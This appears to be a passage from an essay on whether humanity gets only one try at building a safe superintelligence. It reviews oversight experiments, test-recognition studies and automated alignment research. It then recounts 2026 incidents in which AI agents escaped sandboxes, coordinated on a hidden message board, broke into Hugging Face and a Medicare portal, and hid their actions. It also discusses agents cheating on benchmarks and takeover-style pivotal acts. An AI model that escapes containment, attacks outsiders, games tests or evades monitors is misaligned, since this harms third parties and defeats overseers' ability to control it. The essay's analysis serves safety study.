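| First orbital rockets of new American companies, first flight, 2006–2025 | 8 | 1 |
| New types of orbital spacecraft, first flight with people (success = the crew survived), 1961–2024 | 10 | 9 |
| Mars missions launched in the 1960s | 12 | 3 |
| Mars missions launched in the 1970s | 11 | 3 |
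| Mars missions launched in the 1980s and 1990s | 9 | 2 |
| Mars missions launched from 2001 to 2020 | 15 | 14 |

Some of these results are open to dispute. A fourth early American rocket may have reached orbit, and four of the Soviet Mars missions counted as failures sent back some data. Two of the recent missions counted as successes each lost a small lander they carried.

Whether a rocket's first flight succeeds seems to depend more on its maker's experience than on the year. SpaceX, Rocket Lab and five other new companies all lost their first rocket, even though they could draw on half a century of published research. Among the new companies, only Blue Origin reached orbit on its first try, in 2025, after years of flying a smaller rocket to the edge of space. Among the experienced makers, the only failure was SpaceX's Starship.

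The low success rate of new companies is also partly a choice. An uncrewed test rocket is cheap compared with years of extra analysis, so a company may prefer to launch early and learn from any failure. Engineers take more care when people are on board, and the crew survived in nine cases out of ten. The exception was Soyuz 1, which killed the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov in 1967 after several faulty uncrewed test flights. But a success can be lucky. The space shuttle carried people on its first flight in 1981, and NASA later estimated that the early flights had about a one in ten chance of disaster.

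The Mars missions show that a first attempt can benefit from other people's failures. The Soviet Union, the United States and Japan failed on their first try. Since 2003, the European Space Agency, India and the United Arab Emirates have each put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars on their first try, and so has China with the first Mars mission it launched itself. These four came after dozens of earlier missions and could learn from the ones that failed.

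An optimist could therefore compare the first critical try with recent Mars missions, and a pessimist could compare it with those of the 1960s. The pessimist's comparison seems the better starting point, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence. But even the optimist's is alarming, because a success rate of 14 out of 15, though excellent for space probes, means failing about 7% of the time. Hardly anyone would accept a 7% chance of human extinction in return for a new technology. Space agencies reached that rate by learning from the loss of many spacecraft, and AI developers would have to learn as much from the failures of weaker AIs.

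### When there is an opponent

The failure rates of machines are a poor guide to conflicts because an enemy, unlike a leaking valve, looks for the moment when it can do the most damage. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this with the Maginot Line. The French left a gap in their forts at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940, German forces came through the gap quickly and kept French aircraft away from their columns. Some French war games had suggested that this was possible, but the commanders ignored them.

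France's single attempt failed, but Germany's was just as new and succeeded, so the campaign is not evidence that first attempts usually fail. It does show that even a defence that is strong almost everywhere can lose if the attacker can choose where to strike. Allies liberated France four years later, but nobody could rescue humanity if its first attempt at a safe superintelligence failed.

### Which conditions hold for AI

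The successful projects had most of these advantages: a well-tested theory, rehearsal under nearly real conditions and no opponent. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers have none of them. He concludes that competent engineers would refuse the job, as in his example of the anti-ageing virus.

He admits that people can make useful things without a deep theory. Metallurgists before the twentieth century found good alloys by trying out recipes, though they could not predict the metal's crystal structure. An optimist can point out that AI developers have made remarkable progress the same way. But a metallurgist whose alloy cracked could melt it down and try again. Trial and error is therefore a good way to improve AIs that cannot take over, though it is much less reassuring as a way to build the first AI that can.

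The two sides differ most over rehearsal. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody can safely practise with an AI that could win. Optimists can answer that Apollo 11's crew had never practised the last 15 km above the real Moon either. They can add that AI developers can rehearse far more cheaply than NASA could, by putting exact copies of a model in simulated situations. However, NASA knew how gravity would behave in those last 15 km, while AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model's behaviour changes once it can win.

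Whether the AI becomes an opponent depends on whether alignment works. Optimists hope it will help its developers find their mistakes, which a rocket cannot do. Yudkowsky expects it to exploit those mistakes. If he is right, the Maginot Line, which an enemy army bypassed, is a better comparison than Mars Observer, a spacecraft that failed without an opponent.

Nielsen also suggests improving the odds by making the world harder to damage. People manage the danger of fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes rather than by making matches safe, and the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. Similar defences, for example against engineered viruses, could make some AI failures survivable, so that people could learn from them. But Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would discover new dangers much faster than societies can organize against them.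 Some could come from properties of nature that nobody understands yet, as happened with lithium-7, and even an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted might come across one.

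## Experiments on whether safety carries over from weaker to stronger models

Researchers lack a theory of how AI models change as they become more capable, but they can at least measure how well safety methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Many of these experiments pair two existing models, using the weaker one to represent humans and the stronger one to represent an AI more capable than humans.

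### A weak teacher and a strong student

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model can train a much stronger one. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

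The researchers measured success by the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovered. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers (the ceiling) 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in almost every case. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model already understands such questions, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. Rewarding the student for sticking to its own confident answers when the teacher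 disagreed raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student.

Results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered fell as the student got larger. If that trend continued, the method would work even less well for a superintelligence. Using a chain of intermediate models, each training the next, helped on chess. On the last task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the chain made no difference. This is the most worrying result, because developers use such predictions to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless it is improved.

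They also described two ways their setup may be too easy. Their models had read a great deal of text showing human-level knowledge, but no comparable text exists for superhuman knowledge. And a future model will know people so well that it may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's. A further difference is that the students had no aims to conceal, so the experiment tested whether a model can learn correctly from a teacher that makes mistakes, but not whether it would deceive that teacher.

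*Trust Functions* (2026), a later paper, presents a method for sorting the teacher's good labels from its bad ones. It cites earlier findings that confidently wrong labels can ruin the student's training altogether when conditions change. Conditions will change at the first critical try, so a weak teacher would be least reliable then.

### How often a weaker overseer wins

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker AI can keep a stronger one in check, using Elo scores from chess. A player who is d points behind an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), so equal players each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

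They used four games to score each model on overseeing and on getting past an overseer. They measured general ability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote on pairs of answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game grows with general ability. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the AI is 400 points ahead of its overseer.

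| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing AIs is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time.

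These estimates already allow for a chain, in which people use a trusted AI to check a somewhat stronger one, then that one to check the next. In one example, the AI is 500 points ahead of its overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. In a direct contest, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(300/400)), or about 15%.

Suppose people put another AI halfway between the two, 250 points ahead of the overseer in general ability. In this example, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. The intermediate AI is therefore only 50 points ahead of the overseer in the game, and the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(50/400)), or about 43%. The intermediate AI has the same 43% chance against the final one. Both checks have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%. With three steps, the chance of success at each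 step rises to 55%, but the overall chance falls to 16%. So a chain can help, but only a little here, and too many links lower the overall chance.

The percentages are not estimates of the chance of a takeover. The models spanned only 274 points of general ability, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the figures for a gap of 400 are extrapolations. The models schemed because Engels and colleagues told them to, and the experiments tested single steps rather than whole chains. I have more confidence in the general finding that oversight gets harder as the overseen AI gets stronger.

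How much harder oversight becomes depends on the task. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved as their general ability rose, while their opponents hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, but only because stronger models more often wrote working backdoors. Those backdoors were no harder to spot. This suggests that developers could choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

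*FormalJudge* (2026) tested all 16 pairings of four judges and four agents, with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Ordinary AI judges were worse at detecting deception with larger agents, and telling the judges to reason step by step did not reliably help. When the judges used formal verification, even the smallest did well against the largest agents. As with the insulin pump, though, this works only where somebody can state precisely what the program should check.

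Debate is another candidate, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using it to judge answers during training. People may also benefit from debate more than weak AIs do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found this difference by comparing judges while keeping the debater the same. If this holds up, experiments in which a weak model stands in for a person underestimate how well people can judge debates. But the same paper cites evidence that larger and more capable models are more persuasive, so people's advantage over today's weak AI judges might not last against a superintelligent debater.

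### Models that recognize tests

All these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example of a borrower who repays ten dollars in order to get a billion shows why it may not. Researchers have now measured how well models can tell when they are being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

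Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble what a company's customers do.

Models can become more likely to recognize tests during training. In a September 2025 run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose outputs mentioned a possible test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures are minimums because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

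Tests provide weaker evidence of safety when models can recognize them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real opportunities but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of them. If its successor has the same motives but recognizes 95% of tests, that figure drops to 0.5%. The testers would report a fourfold improvement although the successor is no safer. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, when a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing in the test has real consequences.

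Li and colleagues cite several teams who found that recognising a test can change what a model does. These teams located the internal patterns that go with suspecting a test. When they strengthened or removed those patterns, the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. Testers could therefore learn more by suppressing a model's suspicion during a test, but they need access to its internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial systems.

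### AI agents as safety researchers

Other experiments are relevant to the plan to have each generation of AI work out how to align the next. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the same problem Burns and colleagues had studied. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

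The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. Their second-best method worsened performance in programming. Although the best method had worked almost perfectly on small models, Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, one of its large commercial models. Anthropic tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so a better trial might succeed.

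In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, and telling users what they want to hear. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent training methods for a small model. They could see how each method scored on several benchmarks, but not on one that the researchers held back. The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

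Chen and colleagues tested the winning fixes on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used to develop them, and the improvements persisted on the held-out benchmarks. This is evidence that fixes can carry over to larger models. But the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were far weaker than the best current systems, including the agents doing the research.

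The fixes carried over only when the agents had several benchmarks. In one trial, agents used a single benchmark to make a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. Their method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks measuring the same problem, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Developers preparing for a superintelligence would need to know which tests are varied enough, and Chen and colleagues found this hard to predict.

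In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Opus is only slightly stronger, scoring 158 on a general capability index to Sonnet's 156. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet developed its solution by trying more than 50 candidates on the stronger model itself, which would not be safe with an AI that might take over if one candidate went wrong.

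The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to spend up to eight hours devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents averaged 85% over several runs. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good a method is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, which suggests they did not need human guidance for this kind of task.

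In all ten cases, the models became somewhat worse at following instructions after the fix. Each drop was small enough to pass the researchers' check, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, although Kokotajlo expects developers to do such training before a critical try. They also caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but an AI that wanted to sabotage its successor's training would try harder to avoid detection than these agents did.

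### What a steady trend can show

None of these models could have taken over the world, and nobody can safely experiment on one that could. Giving models fake opportunities to take over is a partial substitute, but these tests become less informative as models get better at recognizing them.

An optimist can reply that a steady trend over many generations of models is still evidence. Suppose developers have moved to a stronger model ten times, and their safety methods have worked every time. If each move had a 20% chance of breaking the methods, the probability of ten successes would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the chance were 1%, the probability would be about 90%. Ten successes are therefore about eight times as likely under the lower risk, and someone who had thought the two risks equally likely should now be almost 90% confident of the lower one.

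Evidence from production models is more mixed. In its assessment of this year's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across these models over time, but that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Even if safety methods carried over to the stronger model in every experiment, the results would be better evidence against some dangers than others. If methods tend to become less effective gradually as models grow, ten successes are good evidence that they will also work on the next model. But those successes can't distinguish a loyal AI from one that is behaving well only until it can overpower people.

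If early models were too clumsy to hide bad motives, and researchers looked hard and found none, then later models trained in much the same way are less likely to have them. This is a good reason to study today's models closely while they still make mistakes, but it becomes weaker each time developers change their training methods.

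## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about learning from failure

Christiano and Marks expect people to learn a lot from failures that come before the first critical try. For this to work, people have to notice each failure, contain it and correct its cause before a stronger system arrives. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of outside organisations, in most cases while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. None of these agents could have overpowered humanity, but the companies have published enough dates to show how quickly people noticed the break-ins and what happened next.

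### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. Each agent (a running copy of a model) worked in its own sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions.

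METR sent a small team to OpenAI for six days, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack as a coordinated swarm and often tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

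The agents spent days on the attack, but it was useless even as a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the right answer but believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it, which it did not. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents read the board, called the break-in unethical and left. Another hesitated because it had no authorisation, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO".

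The warning signs went back two months. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. One OpenAI team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not know about the board. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Engineers had rebuilt the service by 8 July, which incidentally wiped the board. That same day, the agents got back online and set up a new board. This first correction failed within a day because the responders dealt with the crash and a known security hole without understanding what the agents were doing.

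The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over suspicious activity in its own systems. Its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access.

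OpenAI then built more isolated sandboxes and extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It already had such monitors but had not run them on these evaluations. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the same incident. For the most severe alerts, staff now have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

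A similar failure followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted until 1 October, so it began on about 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India gives for the escape. OpenAI therefore reacted far faster than in the spring, but its August repairs had not prevented another escape.

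### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open through a misconfiguration. The models broke into three real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it released its report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

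The review had missed a fourth case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic found this only in August, while preparing records for METR. By then three later models had failed in a similar way, all in tests built by the same partner. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it realized its target was real. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and named two forms of misalignment: interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same episode, it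 usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck. A company that had acted only on the July explanation would have closed the internet connection without addressing the models' motives.

Anthropic had taken further steps by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also describes new rules for testing partners, who should confirm that a task is solvable and state what is off limits. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In April it had begun a large security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it had overlooked tests run by outside partners.

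Closing the accidental internet connection would not have been enough to prevent such actions. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, which deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. This is a clear improvement, but 30% is still a high rate for attacking outsiders.

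### The Medicare portal

In the third case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, as part of an internal evaluation that did not involve a hacking test. When an Australian health agency's website blocked its request for data, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It read some non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

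TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts".

The government was also slow to pass on the warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay using emails that a minister released in November. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government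 health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. Australia has since set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

A week before the Medicare news, OpenAI had disclosed six other instances of misbehaving agents, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A review of past runs uncovered much of this activity, so we can't tell from the number how many incidents happened after the August repairs.

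### How long discovery took

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | Late May (one team), 19–20 July (security staff) | Up to 8 weeks | Alarm about OpenAI's own systems |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | The same alarm |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Preparing records for METR |
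| Break-ins by three later Claude models | April or later | 24 July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | OpenAI's review of past runs |

The last three discoveries all resulted from the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was hard to miss, since the agents had crashed a service at OpenAI and then carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions. It led both companies to review their old records. If the agents had been less conspicuous, the January break-in and the one in Australia might still be unknown.

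The delays in the table are also probably shorter than the average for all such failures, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has found. An incident that stays hidden for two years will not appear in any list from 2026.

### Pauses and releases

OpenAI paused twice. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that its largest planned runs stayed on hold after that. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the best example of the process working as intended, because the company found the fault before any customer had the model.

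The other releases fit less well. According to AFP, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then it had known about the Medicare break-in for three weeks, and it did not tell the Australian government for another week. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, less than seven weeks after training had resumed. At Anthropic, three later models had broken into real systems before anyone discovered that an earlier one had done so in January. In these cases, the stronger system arrived before people had finished dealing with the weaker one's failure, or even knew about it.

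### Survivable failures or late discoveries?

People who trust in learning by trial and error can find a lot of support in these incidents. The agents misbehaved while they were still clumsy, and nobody died. One company's disclosure led its competitor to search its own records and publish what it found. Both companies changed how they train and test models, and OpenAI's reaction time fell from weeks in the spring to about a day in September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Companies corrected some failures within days. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model was learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible.

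A pessimist can accept all of this and still worry, because people found most of the failures late, and partly by luck. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. The September escape came after a month of repairs. During the pause that followed, OpenAI set its own agents to attack its defences, and they again escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, and says it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

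The optimist is right that AIs can fail visibly before they are able to win, and that companies learn from those failures. But the agents of 2026 were easy to learn from, because they were trying to pass a test and many of them discussed their plans on a shared board. Getting faster at catching them is only weak evidence that people would catch an AI as patient as the thief in Yudkowsky's loan example.

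Much of the protection also comes from outside the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, so the same model can be far more dangerous without them. Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic tested new ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking system, however, reliably caught such behaviour.

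Nobody has established why the models misbehaved. Both companies suspect training environments that reward cheating, but Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour in such incidents and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months per incident. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four break-ins for at least eight weeks.

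Outsiders also know little about how well the repairs work. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Since 1 October, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without internet access. If these models cause no more break-ins, that will be good evidence that the barrier holds, but it won't show whether the models would still attack outsiders if they got past it.

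## Arguments for a small team and for broad collaboration

The case for letting one small team build the first superintelligence rests on the premise that one success is enough. Suppose people eventually build 100 superintelligences, any one of which could kill everyone, and each has an independent 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all 100 are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But if the first safe one stops anybody from building an unsafe one, only that one has to be right. A single attempt with a 60% chance of success would then be better for humanity than a hundred attempts with a 99% chance each.

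The comparison is biased toward the small team because it assumes that the first safe AI can stop all the others. It also overstates the risk from the hundred. If the safe AIs stopped an unsafe one 99 times out of 100, each new system would carry only a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and humanity would have a 99% chance of avoiding disaster from all of them. So the choice between one team and many depends heavily on how much power a single AI would have to do good or harm in a world with other AIs.

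### Everyone, a majority or a small group

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (eds. Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails as soon as a small group defects. A majority strategy needs most of a legislature, most voters or most countries. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to carry out a specific task.

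He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majority strategies sometimes work, but they take decades and much luck, and history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He therefore thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than changing global politics.

However, people cannot simply pick the strategy they like best. Yudkowsky thinks that what AIs can do to one another is a fact of nature that determines which strategies can succeed.

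| What an unfriendly AI can do | What friendly AIs can do | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of friendly AIs can protect humanity from a few unfriendly ones | A majority of developers who build safely |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | One friendly AI, with the help of human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones | One success, with room for earlier failures |
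| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past that threshold can stop hostile AIs or protect people from them | One success, on the first try |
| A single AI can destroy humanity even if friendly AIs try to prevent it | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another | Every developer, every time |

The fourth case is the same as the one with the 37% chance, except that people keep building, so the chance keeps falling. Yudkowsky compared it to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later. He argued that building AIs that choose to stay below a fixed level of ability doesn't help either, unless they are strong enough to prevent or defeat AIs without that limit.

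Yudkowsky planned for the third case, which he called a first-mover effect. In his example, two AI projects are almost level, but one AI works out how proteins fold three days before the other, builds molecular machines six hours before it, and takes everything by using them to disable the other project. He also thought self-improvement might have a threshold like a nuclear reactor's. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces about 1,670 in total before the process dies out. At an average of 1.0006, the process can continue until something else stops it.

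Later events have undercut the protein example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, other groups soon had similar programs, and no race to build molecular machines followed. But AlphaFold was a narrow tool with no goals in the wider world, so its history is weak evidence about what a general superintelligence could do with a short lead.

Yudkowsky also argued for preparing for the third case even if it was not certain, because an AI designed to stay friendly in extreme conditions should stay friendly in milder ones, just as a car can drive over a bridge built for trucks. If no sharp jump came, he thought, people could switch to the majority strategy and would have lost nothing. This is reasonable for designing an AI but less so for designing an organization. A team that spends ten years in secret because it expects a sudden jump will have made few allies,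 and nobody outside will have checked its work. If progress turns out to be gradual, the team cannot easily make up for those years.

Since 2008, the small-team strategy at one end of Yudkowsky's scale has become harder, while the strategy at the other end, which needs everyone to cooperate, may have become easier. A hundred million dollars no longer pays for a serious attempt at the most advanced AI, so even a team of twenty people now needs investors or a government behind it. Few organizations can train such a model, because training takes enormous data centres, which are also hard to hide. While that remains true, a strategy that needs "everyone" may need only a dozen companies and a few governments. Getting them to cooperate would still be difficult, but it is not the hopeless task Yudkowsky had in mind.

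He did not think more money would have fixed the shortage of good work. He feared that a Manhattan Project for friendly AI would produce more useless work than useful work. He expected that if a big foundation offered a hundred million dollars for research on the subject, a thousand scientists with no real interest in it would rewrite their grant proposals to mention it. While nobody paid for such work, he thought, the people who did it at least cared about it.

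### Pivotal acts

A safe AI does not make the world safe on its own, since another company can still launch an unsafe one. For one success to be enough, those who hold the safe AI have to use it for a pivotal act, one that ends the danger from others. Yudkowsky's stand-in example from 2022 is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. He used the example to convey how powerful such an AI would have to be, and did not recommend carrying it out.

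The example also shows why a pivotal act does not avoid the first critical try. An AI that can destroy every GPU on Earth against the will of the companies and armies that own them is probably close to being able to disempower everyone. The team would have to trust the AI with that power before knowing whether it would stay aligned once it had it. A weaker AI would be safer to launch but might not be able to carry out the act.

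Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to planning for a pivotal act. He argued that a company that intends to shut down all its competitors by force, even without violence, gives them a reason to fear it, and so to hurry and share less. The plan also harms the company itself, because employees who dislike the idea leave, and those who stay have to wonder how their colleagues will use the power. Critch also thought that people who argue for acting alone underrate the alternatives. An AI capable of a pivotal act could instead help produce evidence that persuades governments of the danger, and they can then regulate with some legitimacy. He prefers the idea of a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions make the world safer.

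The economist Robin Hanson had raised the same objection in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He wrote that if a team announced it was building an AI to take over the world, most people who thought it could succeed would treat the announcement as an act of war, however kind the team said the AI would be. He added that Yudkowsky should go ahead anyway if he was sure, but that the urgency came from most AI researchers disagreeing with him. If they agreed with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected governments to regulate AI about as strictly as nuclear weapons.

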